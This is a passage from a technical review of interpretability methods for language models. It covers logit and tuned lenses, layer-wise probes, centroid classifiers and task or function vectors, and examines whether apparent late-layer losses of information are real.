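| Layer 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 | +5.4 |
| Layer 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 | +2.9 |
| Layer 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 |

The correction is largest at layer 6, then shrinks until it vanishes at the last layer. Its relative effect is largest after layer 0, where it triples the accuracy.

Neither accuracy curve falls in the later layers, even though many correct predictions are lost there. Both curves are averages, so they fall only where losses outnumber gains. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at one or more layers for 47% of all tokens, but the final accuracy is 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, some earlier layer ranked the correct token first and the last layer did not. Some of these early successes must be luck, since a reading that favours "the" everywhere will be right whenever the next word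 is "the".

*An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) followed GPT-2's predictions in this way on questions about a set of documents. It counted the layers between the first correct prediction and the point where that prediction became final. The count was highest when the relevant document was in the middle of the input.

The last step can improve predictions on one metric and worsen them on another. *Darkness Visible* also compared predictions for 77,950 tokens in highly predictable contexts before and after the final MLP. The MLP moved 7,674 correct tokens into first place and displaced 3,530 from it, so accuracy rose, but the average probability of the correct token fell by 0.02.

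### When drift could cause a late fall

The shrinking correction in the table supports the earlier point that drift explains poor early readings more easily than a fall after a peak. Drift could still contribute to such a fall in two ways. The first is a dip that recovers by the end. The middle layers might suit the output matrix better than the layers just before the last, particularly where the last layer changes the encoding sharply, as Belrose and colleagues often observed. Outlier dimensions that appear after the peak could have the same effect. In either case, the measured accuracy would fall for a few layers and then return to the model's true accuracy.

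In the other case, the class signal moves permanently into directions that the output matrix does not use. The lens curve then falls and stays low, correctly showing that the model can no longer output the answer. A retrained classifier may still be able to recover the information.

If drift alone causes the fall in accuracy, and an affine map can describe that drift, the fall should mostly disappear when researchers switch from the logit lens to the tuned lens. In the one clear test so far, Belrose and colleagues found that the late fall after deliberately wrong demonstrations remains under the tuned lens, which suggests that drift alone does not explain it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) made the same switch in a study of yes/no questions, and its layer-by-layer results did not change much. The paper calls that check exploratory, and it used 100 prompts, one random seed and only some of the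 layers.

### The cost of imitating the final output

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can hide a late drop in accuracy. Suppose, as in the three-number example, that a late layer subtracts 3 from the first number of every state and so pushes every answer towards "Positive". Before this layer, the unfavourable reviews are at (2, 1, 0), and the logit lens classifies them correctly. A tuned lens trained on these prompts at the same point learns to subtract 3 as well, because that best matches the final output. It decodes (−1, 1, 0) and misclassifies every unfavourable review. The accuracy curve then shows no peak, although the state before the late layer supported the right answer.

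In practice, researchers train the lens on general text, so it would learn an override this fully only if the override were common there. But the tuned lens is still biased against showing a mid-layer peak, so finding a peak is stronger evidence than not finding one. A curve without a peak is only weak evidence that there was nothing to lose. In their survey, Barez and colleagues raise the related concern that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps and give predictions that resemble the final output. They cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

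The target also affects predictions from the early layers. If a state contains almost no information about the next word, predicting the average distribution minimises the KL divergence, and that distribution favours common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common words dominate the early tuned-lens predictions, while the logit lens on the same layers mostly gives words outside the thousand most frequent. The paper treats the logit lens as unreliable here, but it also raises the possibility that the common words come from the training of the maps and aren't guesses by the model.

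*What do your logits know?* (2026) provides direct evidence that the tuned lens misses information in the middle layers. It trained classifiers to recover two properties of the input, a noise level and an attribute. The classifiers did best at an intermediate layer when given hidden states but at the final layer when given tuned-lens logits, and the intermediate logits were almost always significantly worse. However, last-layer hidden states were typically about as good as the best ones, so these results are weak evidence that the later layers lose information.

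Researchers can avoid the problem by training the same kind of lens on the true probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F ...") generated by random processes whose exact next-letter probabilities they knew. For most combinations of process and model, a lens trained on these probabilities came closer to them than the model's own output did, so the model's states supported better predictions than the model made.

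I don't think this shows a late decline, because the lens, unlike the output matrix, was trained to match the true probabilities of each process. Balcells and colleagues also found that linear probes for the process's hidden state reached high accuracy in the early to middle layers and stayed high after that.

### Keeping the later MLPs

Li and Janson's alternative, the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, takes the hidden state at the last position after layer l and runs the remaining layers on it. The MLPs work as usual, but each later attention step adds a fixed vector in place of its normal output, so no more information arrives from other tokens. Training adjusts these vectors to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. In GPT-2 XL, the lens has at most 76,800 trained parameters, compared with more than 2.5 million in the tuned lens's map for a single layer.

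The OCA lens translates mostly through the model's own MLPs, so it can handle changes in encoding that no affine map could. In GPT-2 XL, its prediction loss drops below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens does not reach even at the last layer. By that depth, the final position already holds nearly all the information needed to reproduce the model's output, at least on average.

The tuned lens can also succeed for the wrong reason. The state at layer 10 may contain clues to what attention will bring in at layer 20, and an affine map can use that correlation. Li and Janson tested for this by altering hidden states and checking whether the lens's prediction and the model's output changed together. The OCA lens did better than the tuned lens at every layer, on both the size and direction of the changes.

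The OCA lens helps narrow down the cause of a late drop in accuracy. A logit-lens curve can fall because of anything the later layers do. The OCA lens leaves the later MLPs in place, so if its accuracy at layer 20 is higher than the model's, the likely cause of the drop is what attention brings to the last position after layer 20.

Li and Janson compared the two lenses in GPT-2 XL on 15 text-classification datasets, with 2,000 samples from each. They measured each lens's gain as the accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of the model's output. The gain was larger under the OCA lens on 12 of the 15 datasets with correct demonstrations and on 11 with false ones. On DBPedia, where the task is to name the topic of a Wikipedia entry, the gain with correct demonstrations was 18.0 percentage points under the OCA lens but 2.9 under the tuned lens, which therefore missed most of the peak in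 accuracy. Picking the best of many layers inflates such gains a little, but with 2,000 samples the sampling error is only about one point.

The OCA lens still imitates the final output, so it could in principle hide an override too, though it has far fewer trained parameters with which to do so.

### Scoring only the answer options

The choice of candidate tokens can change a lens curve as much as the choice of lens. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to four-option multiple-choice questions. They counted a layer as right if the correct letter had the highest logit among A, B, C and D, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. They tested four models with two to eight billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets.

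Accuracy stayed near 25%, the level expected from guessing, through the early layers and then jumped. In Qwen3-4B, the jump came at layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this model averaged 26% before layer 25 and 87% from that layer on, with 86% at the final layer. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, final accuracy was higher than the average for the layers after the jump.

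The clearest exception is Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Its accuracy averaged 41% from layer 23 on and was 32% at the final layer. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about five points. After fine-tuning, the same model's accuracy rose from 31% to 40%. One case out of 16, with so few questions, is weak evidence of a late drop.

Scoring only the options raises accuracy in the first layers, because guessing among four letters is right a quarter of the time, while the top token in the whole vocabulary is almost never right that early. It can also remove a fall in accuracy in the later layers. Suppose the correct letter, B, has a logit of 12 at layer 25, the next-best letter has 10, and the best token outside the options has 11. At layer 30, the three logits are 13, 11 and 14. B leads the next-best letter by 2 at both layers, so the model's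 preference among the options has not changed. But B is the top token in the whole vocabulary only at layer 25, so accuracy measured by the top token would fall.

The choice of labels matters too. The curve for Qwen3-4B looked much the same with the numerals 1 to 4 as with letters. With i, ii, iii and iv, accuracy began to rise at the same layer but rose more gradually. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also warn that a middle layer may favour another form of the right answer, such as "b" or "second", which their scoring does not count.

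## Classifiers trained on each layer

A probe can pick up directions that a lens misses. If a probe trained on one layer fails at another, the information may be lost or encoded differently. Researchers can tell these apart only by training a new probe at each layer, and the result holds only for the kind of classifier they train. The same ambiguity arises when a probe trained on one token or model fails on another.

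*Knowing Before Answering* trains probes to classify whether the documents supplied with a question contain one answer, no answer or conflicting answers, and tests whether a probe trained on one model works on another. Four of its models are the OLMo-2-1B base model and three fine-tuned variants. Probes trained separately on each version had an accuracy of 0.75 on the base model and 0.77 or 0.78 on the variants. Probes trained on one variant also worked on the other two, but probes did not transfer between the base model and the variants. A difference in encoding explains this better than the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning introduced a linear representation that the base model lacks, because the base model's own probe did nearly as well as the others.

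A successful transfer is easier to interpret. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, averaged a model's hidden states over all questions it gave the same answer to, such as "Argentina", and checked whether new questions with that answer had states near the average. In Llama-3.1-8B, averages built from one type of question, such as people's citizenship, identified the model's answer to other types, such as where a town is, 91% of the time. Averages built from all types reached 94%. The model must encode the answer in much the same way across question types.

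### Encoding, merging and copying

Hakaze Cho and colleagues used both retrained and transferred classifiers to study in-context learning in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (posted October 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They propose that it happens in three steps. In the review prompt, the model would first encode each review in the hidden state of the colon before its label. Attention heads would then merge this encoding into the label token that follows. Finally, heads at the last colon would attend to label tokens whose merged content resembles the new review and copy their label information. The account of Wang and colleagues does not include the colon step, because label words collect information directly from the text.

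The study tests Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Falcon (7B and 40B) on six datasets: three sets of film reviews (SST-2, MR and the five-grade SST-5), financial news to sort by sentiment, questions to sort by type, and news items to sort by topic. Each prompt has four demonstrations, and each dataset supplies 512 test inputs. Most results are averages over the datasets for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

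To measure the encoding step, Cho and colleagues listed each text's 64 nearest neighbours among the 512, first using the model's hidden states and then using vectors from a separate model built for comparing texts. The two lists would overlap by 12.5% by chance. At the colon, the overlap grew over roughly the first 28 layers and stayed high to the end, so this measure, which uses no trained classifier, shows no marked late loss there.

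To study the merging step, they compared the colon's state at one layer with the label token's state at the next. They used the letters A, B and C as labels, because real label words would make texts of the same class look alike before any copying. The similarity grew slowly and then jumped, after the encoding at the colon had stopped improving. The number of heads attending strongly from the label token to the colon peaked at the same depth. Using wrong labels barely changed these counts, so the heads apparently copy the text's encoding whether or not the label fits it. Heads attending from the last colon to the label tokens were most common in later layers, and more than half of them did not favour the correct label.

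Cho and colleagues then cut the attention links behind each step in Llama 3 8B, starting from the bottom layer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 68.55%. Without demonstrations, the model scores 50.65%.

| Link cut | Lowest 25% of layers | Lowest 50% | Lowest 75% | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −5.0 | −15.8 | −23.4 | −30.6 |
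| Query text to the last colon | −13.9 | −21.1 | −24.7 | −28.4 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label | −2.2 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Label to the last colon | −5.1 | −10.0 | −11.4 | −10.2 |

Cutting the same number of random links lowered accuracy by less than two points in all but one case. The links behind the encoding step matter most. Removing the merging step lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, much less than the three-step account would suggest. Label tokens may also collect information from the text directly, as Wang and colleagues proposed. Cutting every link from the labels to the last colon lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, whereas removing the demonstrations lowered it by 17.9, so some of the demonstrations' benefit must reach the last colon by other routes. The paper describes one such route, in which a colon attends to earlier colons.

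The merging link has an effect only in the lower half of the network. Extending the cut to the upper half has no additional effect, so further copying along this link does not appear to be necessary there.

### Two ways of reading the same state

For most of their classification tests, Cho and colleagues used the nearest-average classifier mentioned earlier, with averages, or centroids, taken from 256 labelled prompts at each layer. The squared distance between a state h and a centroid c is

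|h − c|² = |h|² − 2h·c + |c|²

The term |h|² is the same for every label, so the nearest centroid is the one with the highest value of h·c − ½|c|². This score is linear in h, which makes the centroid classifier a simple linear probe.

They compared it with the model's own output head on the same states of Llama 3 70B, taken from the last colon:

| Reader | Layer 34 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | 49.29% | 66.19% |
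| Centroid classifier, retrained at each layer | 84.27% | 83.24% |

Between layer 34 and the final layer, the centroid classifier's accuracy falls by one percentage point, while the output head's rises by 17. With 3,072 test prompts, the sampling error of a one-point difference is about 0.9 points, so the classifier's decline could easily be chance. The 46 upper layers seem to make the label easier for the output head to decode without changing how separable it is. Cho and colleagues conclude that the lower layers classify the input and the upper layers convert the result into output words. Dropping the upper layers made the model 2.38 times as fast, and they suggest doing so when only a class is needed.

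At the last layer, the centroid classifier and the output head still differ by 17 points. Lost information cannot explain this gap, because both read the same state. The centroid classifier has the advantage of learning from 256 labelled prompts, and it can correct for any constant preference among the labels. The output head can use only what the model has extracted from four demonstrations. The paper reports that its answers favour labels that appear often in the demonstrations or close to the query.

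In another of the paper's tests, the output head's accuracy did decline in the late layers. On SST-2 with Llama 3 8B, it rose to nearly 100% around layer 18, and some intermediate layers did better than the last one. By itself, this lens curve has all the ambiguities discussed earlier.

A flat centroid curve is good evidence that a property stays readable, but a falling curve is weaker evidence that the property is lost. Even when the classifier is retrained at each layer, a few large, irrelevant numbers in the state can dominate its score. Suppose the first number in the state is +2 or −2 depending on the class, and the second is random noise with a standard deviation of 100. With 128 training examples per class, the centroids differ by 4 in the first number and typically by about 12.5 in the second, by chance. The classifier multiplies each number by the corresponding difference, so the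 class contributes 8 to its score and the noise contributes about 1,250. Accuracy is then close to 50%. After both numbers are rescaled to the same variance, the classifier gets almost every example right.

Values in real models can be this uneven. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. To prevent dimensions with very large values from dominating the distances, Rana keeps the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescales each to the same variance before finding the nearest centroid. Cho and colleagues use plain distances.

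### A classifier moved to the label token

The comparison at layer 34 concerns the last colon, where the model gives its answer. Information copied from a demonstration first reaches that demonstration's label token. The evidence of a late decline at the label token comes from a centroid classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on the colon before the label and applied to the label token at the same layer. They used SST-2 and MR, once with correct labels and once with wrong ones. A wrong label names the wrong class, so a correct classification must come from the review.

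In the layers where copying happens, the classifier was highly accurate with both kinds of label, and more accurate with the correct ones. This is good evidence that, after copying, the label token encodes the review's class in a similar way to the colon. Accuracy declined after layer 35. The paper infers that the two tokens stop sharing information in the later layers, which agrees with its count of copying heads.

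Copying may well end there, but that alone would not lower the classifier's accuracy, because anything attention has written into the label token's residual stream remains unless a later layer removes it. Something else must have changed. Later layers may have deleted or re-encoded the class at the label token, or changed the encoding at the colon, where the training examples come from.

If the colon's encoding changes, accuracy can fall without any change at the label token. Suppose that at layer 30 the colon's state is (2, 0) after an unfavourable review and (−2, 0) after a favourable one. Attention copies this at half strength, so the label token's state is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The classifier's centroids are the colon's two states, and it classifies every label token correctly. By layer 40, the colon encodes the class in the second number, as (0, 2) or (0, −2), while the label token's state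 is unchanged and still distinguishes the classes. A classifier trained on the colon at layer 40 is still perfect there. But each label token state is now √5 away from both centroids, so the classifier does no better than chance on the label token, and accuracy there falls from 100% to 50%.

The states at the two tokens probably diverge somewhat, because the model uses the one at the colon to predict a label and, in the study's template, the one at the label token to predict a line break. The states probably reflect these different predictions more in layers closer to the output.

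The label word's own meaning could also cause a decline. Suppose an unfavourable review adds 1 to the number that the classifier uses, and the wrong label "Positive" subtracts 0.6. The total is 0.4, and the classifier classifies the review correctly. If later layers double the label's contribution, the total becomes −0.2 and the classifier is wrong, even though the review's contribution has not changed. With correct labels, the two contributions have the same sign, so doubling the label's contribution would not lower accuracy, and a decline would need another explanation.

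Cho and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the label from the label tokens themselves. But this classifier can succeed by recognising the word, without any information about the review.

To settle the question, researchers would need to retrain the classifier at each layer to predict a review's class from the state at its label token. Half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones would be labelled "Positive", and the rest "Negative", so a classifier that could read only the label word would score 50%. High accuracy after layer 35 would mean that the class is still present and that the decline came from a change of encoding. A fall to 50% would mean that this kind of classifier can no longer find the class at that token. The counts of copying heads suggest that the wrong labels should not disrupt the copying itself.

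A quicker check is to apply the classifier trained on the colon at layer 30 to the label token at layer 40. This would succeed in the example with two numbers because the label token still uses the old encoding. Failure would be harder to interpret, as with any transferred classifier.

Even if the class does disappear from the label token, attention heads at the last colon may already have copied the necessary information. Patching experiments can test this.

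The identity of a token can mislead probes in other settings too. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. The prediction rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often marks a point where the model revises its reasoning, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without that word. The model may represent the extra work to come, or the probe may only have learned to add tokens at the word "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues point out that their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

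### Properties that fade and properties that last

Researchers have used retrained probes to follow quite different properties through the network, and the shape of the curve varies with the property.

Li and Subramani probed 25 models in six languages for two properties of a word: its dictionary form, which is "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They read both from the model's state at the word's position. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, and accuracy fell with depth in every family of models. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Inflection stayed readable throughout, with accuracy near or above 0.9 in most languages. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar curves, so a switch to an encoding that such a network could read does not fully explain the fall.

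The two tasks are not equally hard, though, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. They also gave every word form a random label and trained probes to predict it. For dictionary forms, the probes did about as well on the random labels as on the real ones. High accuracy in the early layers therefore shows mostly that a probe can recognise the individual word. Information about the current word's identity fades with depth, becoming less useful as the model's state turns into a prediction of the next word.

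In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, linear probes read the position of the relevant document from the last token. Their accuracy declined in the later layers only when that document was in the middle of the 30 in the input. When it was at the start or end, accuracy stayed close to perfect after the early layers. When the input was instead a list of 100 pairs of random codes and the model had to look one up, probe accuracy rose to 100% by layer 13.

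The model needs a document's position only until attention has fetched the content, but this doesn't explain why the positions of documents at the edges stayed readable. The difference may come from how the states are arranged. In the study's visualisations of the middle layers, states for neighbouring positions lie next to each other along a path, so a position in the middle has two neighbours and a position at either end has only one. If the later layers blur this path slightly, a linear probe will confuse the middle positions first. This could produce the decline without erasing the position.

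The same study shows that a property a probe can detect may have little effect on the model's answer. On the lookup task, there was always a layer where the probe found the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered incorrectly.

*Knowing Before Answering* tested 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, and probe accuracy fell in the later layers of most of them. Its 2,391 questions were about invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Each question came with three sets of five documents: one set with the answer, one without it, and one with two conflicting answers. A classifier based on word counts alone scored 0.36, close to the chance level of 0.33, whereas the best probe for each model scored between 0.69 and 0.91. The signal therefore comes from what the model computes. Probe accuracy peaked unusually early in OLMo-3.1-32B and the smallest model,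 and it jumped up and down from layer to layer in Granite-3.1-8B. Accuracy at each layer was measured on about 717 validation examples, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.85, so small differences between layers may be noise.

These models probably had not used the information by the time it faded. Qwen3.5-9B scored at most 0.34 when prompts told it to refuse or to report a conflict where appropriate, while its probe reached 0.91. The model's behaviour hardly depended on whether the documents contained an answer, so losing that information in the upper layers would have had little effect on what it did.

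Rana reports a plateau instead. Rana tested four models, with one to nine billion parameters, on 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose state was nearest to the centroid for the model's own answer jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Across the four models, this share peaked at 86% to 94% and was still within two percentage points of the peak nine-tenths of the way through the network. Randomly assigning the answers gave 6% to 8%. Removing the directions that the output matrix uses for the answers' names made almost no difference, so the centroids reflect more than preparation to output a particular word.

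This plateau is expected because the centroids represent the answer that the model goes on to give, and that answer must still be present in the last state for the output matrix to produce it. When Rana built the centroids from the true answers instead, they identified the true answer in only 61% to 75% of questions at the same depth. The plateau therefore shows that the model's own answer stays readable, but not that the information used to reach it does.

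Merzouk and colleagues join the states of all layers into one long vector and train a single probe on it to predict output length, so their results don't show which layers held the information or whether it plateaued or declined across layers. On natural-language tasks, the predictions made before the answer began had 0.57 to 0.88 times the error of a constant guess. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the layer-24 part of the probe's direction lengthened or shortened the answers as intended, while adding the parts for layers 8 and 16 gave irregular results. This suggests that the direction has an effect in the upper part of the network, although the experiment had no random direction for comparison.

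A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, for instance so that a search engine can compare it with others. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that intermediate layers often give better embeddings than the last one. This fits the idea that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, since a good embedding has to reflect a text's general meaning. But many embedding tests only measure the angle between two vectors, without training anything. A few dimensions with large values can distort that angle even when a retrained classifier can still recover the meaning.

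Training scores a model only on its predictions. The state at a token must therefore keep what the output there depends on, and earlier layers must keep any information that later attention copies until it has been copied. Anything else can fade without hurting the predictions. The class of a demonstration can fade at its label token, because the next token is only a line break, but the label of the new review must remain at the last colon, because it is the answer. A decline in accuracy at the last colon would therefore be more worrying than the one at the label token, but Cho and colleagues found almost none there with a retrained classifier.

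### Deleting what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and let the model continue:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. If deleting this direction from the state lowers the model's accuracy, researchers conclude that the model needs the property, and if accuracy holds, that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still in the state after the deletion.

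His example is a state that contains the same value y twice, h = (y, y). If the first number is set to zero, a probe that reads it stops working, but a new probe can read y from the second. If the model relies on the first number, its accuracy collapses even though the state still contains y. If the model relies on the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it depends entirely on y.

Jiang checked this by training a new probe after each deletion. Most of his models were small, with four layers, and were trained on artificial tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, but the new probe predicted the nesting depth as well as before.

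To test this properly, he repeated the deletion with a new probe each time until no linear probe did better than chance. Removing all of these directions lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. One of the models was Mamba, which is recurrent rather than a transformer. Deleting a single direction from it had lowered accuracy on one task by only 0.02%, which would have suggested that the property was irrelevant. The experiments used small models fine-tuned for simple tasks, and a property encoded non-linearly could survive even repeated deletion.

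After deleting copied information at a late layer to test whether the model still needs it, researchers should therefore train new probes both at that layer and at later ones. In the astronomy model described earlier, a new probe could not recover the property immediately after the deletion, but the property was readable again one attention step later.

Jiang also notes that the usual software for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation but all the others before it. The last point on a curve therefore comes from a vector that is scaled differently. This difference alone could make a probe trained on the layer below fail on the last layer. It could also change the accuracy of a centroid classifier, which depends on distances.

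In every pretrained model he examined, the probe was most accurate several layers after the point where deleting its direction did the most damage. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on it. The layers most sensitive to the property may come well before the layer where probe accuracy starts to fall.

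## Inserting task vectors at different layers

Researchers insert a task vector while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations, to test whether the vector holds enough information to replace them. Deleting information from a hidden state instead tests whether the model needs that information. Accuracy is usually highest when researchers insert the vector at an early or middle layer, and insertions near the end give low accuracy. Part of this drop may occur only because few layers remain after a late insertion, but the drop also depends on how researchers obtain the vector.

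### The dummy-query procedure

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" as an example. The task is to name a colour, and the right answer is "Yellow". To test a task vector from layer L, they proceed as follows:

1. They write the demonstrations and then a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. They run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L.
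3. They start a second run on "Corn →" alone.
4. When this run reaches layer L, they replace the arrow's state with the saved one, and the remaining layers continue from there.
5. They check whether the model answers "Yellow".

The dummy query ensures that the saved state can't contain the answer to the real one. The second prompt has no demonstrations for the later layers to copy from. Hendel and colleagues also tried using the real query in the first run while blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly.

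The experiments covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, and 18 tasks with one-token answers. The tasks included finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word, forming a past tense and naming a country's capital. Average accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, although they had between 28 and 60 layers. At each model's best layer, the vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

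The results behind these averages varied widely by task. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for the past tense gave 100% accuracy, against 98% with demonstrations. The vector for finding the previous letter of the alphabet gave 34%, against 50% with demonstrations. In the smallest Pythia model, the vector for translating English into Spanish gave 26%, against 76% with demonstrations.

A task vector can also override demonstrations of another task. Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for the "-ing" form while the prompt showed how to form the past tense. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. They do not explain how the model forms and uses these vectors.

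### When the saved state already contains an answer

The state at the last arrow changes as the model computes its answer, so a state saved late may encode the answer to the dummy query. Suppose that in a 12-layer model, attention brings the task to the arrow in layers 5 and 6 and brings the query word there in layers 7 and 8. Layers 9 and 10 then compute the answer. The dummy query is "Plum" and the real query is "Corn".

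| Layer of the saved state | Contents of the saved state | Answer after insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No task yet | A guess |
| 6 | The colour task | Yellow |
| 8 | The colour task and "Plum" | Purple |
| 10 | The colour task, "Plum" and "Purple" | Purple |

Accuracy falls from 100% at layer 6 to 0% at layer 8, even though the state still contains the task at layers 8 and 10. The insertion fails because the layers that would have fetched "Corn" have already run, and the saved state overwrites what they wrote at the arrow.

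Inserting a task vector at the last layer makes the model repeat its answer to the dummy query, because the output depends only on the state at the last position, which the insertion replaces. If that answer was correct, the insertion succeeds only when the dummy query and the new query have the same answer. With k equally common answers, this happens in one case out of k. Accuracy at this layer is therefore near 50% for a balanced two-label sentiment task and near zero for capital cities, whatever else the final state contains.

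One experiment suggests that, by the middle of the network, inserting a state from another prompt can replace information about the real query with information about the other prompt's query. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) inserted states from prompts with a different query at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. When the receiving prompt had eight demonstrations of the same task, the insertion lowered average accuracy over seven datasets from just under 80% to 56%. Missing task information is an unlikely cause of the drop, because both prompts demonstrated the task.

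Researchers can check for this by counting how often the model outputs the dummy query's answer, "Purple". If it usually does, the saved state has shifted from representing the task to representing an answer. If the model's errors are unrelated to the dummy query, the failure needs another explanation.

### Function vectors

Function vectors largely avoid this problem. To build one, Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) first record the output of every attention head at the last token of 100 prompts for a task, each with ten demonstrations. They then average each head's output over the prompts, so most of the detail about individual queries cancels out.

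They then look for the heads that carry the task. For this they use prompts with shuffled labels, in which the demonstrations no longer show a consistent task. They replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure how much the probability p of the right answer rises:

effect of a head = p(with the head's task average) − p(without it)

They average this effect over tasks and prompts and keep the heads with the largest averages, which in GPT-J are 10 of the 448 heads, mostly from the early-middle layers. These heads attend mainly to the labels in the demonstrations. The sum of their average outputs for one task is that task's function vector, v.

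Todd and colleagues add v to the existing state at the last token:

h′(l) = h(l) + v

Unlike replacement, addition leaves in place whatever the position has already collected about the real query.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" reports results for six tasks, scoring only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. Adding a function vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding the average hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

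Task vectors had almost no effect when added in late layers. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy fell sharply after layer 48. The largest models had the strongest effects in the earlier layers and the sharpest drop.

Todd and colleagues add the same vector at every layer, so the drop in accuracy at later layers cannot mean that the vector has lost information. The state that receives the vector changes, as does the number of layers left to act on it. They argue that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the middle layers, and that these computations carry out the task. They reason that if the vector only pushed the output towards certain words, the residual stream should transmit that push equally well from any layer.

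Antonyms support the view that the vector does more than add a fixed offset. Suppose that adding the same vector a to the vector for any word gave the vector for its antonym. Then

big + a = small and small + a = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2a = 0, so a would have to be zero and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. Yet a single function vector makes the model give antonyms in both directions, so some later computation must combine that vector with the query.

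Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector works only by favouring likely answers. They decoded the GPT-J vectors with the output matrix and built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words by the same amounts. On antonyms, accuracy was 48.2% with the original vector and 4.8% with the new one. On capitals, it was 83.2% and 58.1%. Favouring certain output words can therefore account for much of the effect on some tasks but little on others.

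The vector's length may also contribute to the late drop. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller part of a late state. It could therefore lose some of its effect even where enough layers remain to carry out the task.

### Vectors trained for each layer

If late layers could not use a task vector at all, no vector would work there. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a separate vector for each layer. They added a vector θ to the last token's state and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

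−log p(correct answer | query, θ)

The model's weights stayed fixed while the vector was trained. For antonyms, 240 word pairs were used for training and another 160 to decide when to stop. The other datasets included capital cities, capital letters, film-review sentiment and types of question. Two more, SNLI and RTE, involve judging whether one sentence follows from another.

At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors reached an average accuracy of 83.5% without demonstrations. A state from another prompt, as in Hendel and colleagues' method, reached 37.8%, and a function vector reached 37.3%. The trained vectors did better than both at every layer, especially the late ones. Their accuracy also declined with depth, but they still had a clear effect near the last layer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model can use a task vector at any depth.

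They then used film reviews to examine how early and late vectors work. After adding a vector, they followed the last token's state through the remaining layers with the logit lens. They also measured the state's alignment with the label words by averaging its cosine similarity to the output-matrix rows for "positive" and "negative".

A vector added at layer 8 improved these measures only after several more layers, while one added at layer 24 improved them immediately. Decoding the vectors directly with the output matrix produced words related to the task for the layer 24 vector, but unrelated words for the layer 8 vector.

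Yang and colleagues added vectors at every second layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the change between these two patterns occurs at layers 18 to 20. At about this depth, the logit lens also begins to do clearly better in ordinary runs with demonstrations than in runs without them. The ordinary state is by then already turning towards the label words. A state saved after layer 20 would therefore probably favour the label of its own review, which is wrong for about half of the other reviews.

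### Rotation by the later layers

To describe what happens to a vector on its way to the output, Yang and colleagues looked for a matrix W that satisfies

final state with θ − final state without θ ≈ Wθ

They fitted a separate W for each insertion layer. A single vector would show how W acts in only one direction, so they created many slightly different vectors by adding random noise half as long as θ.

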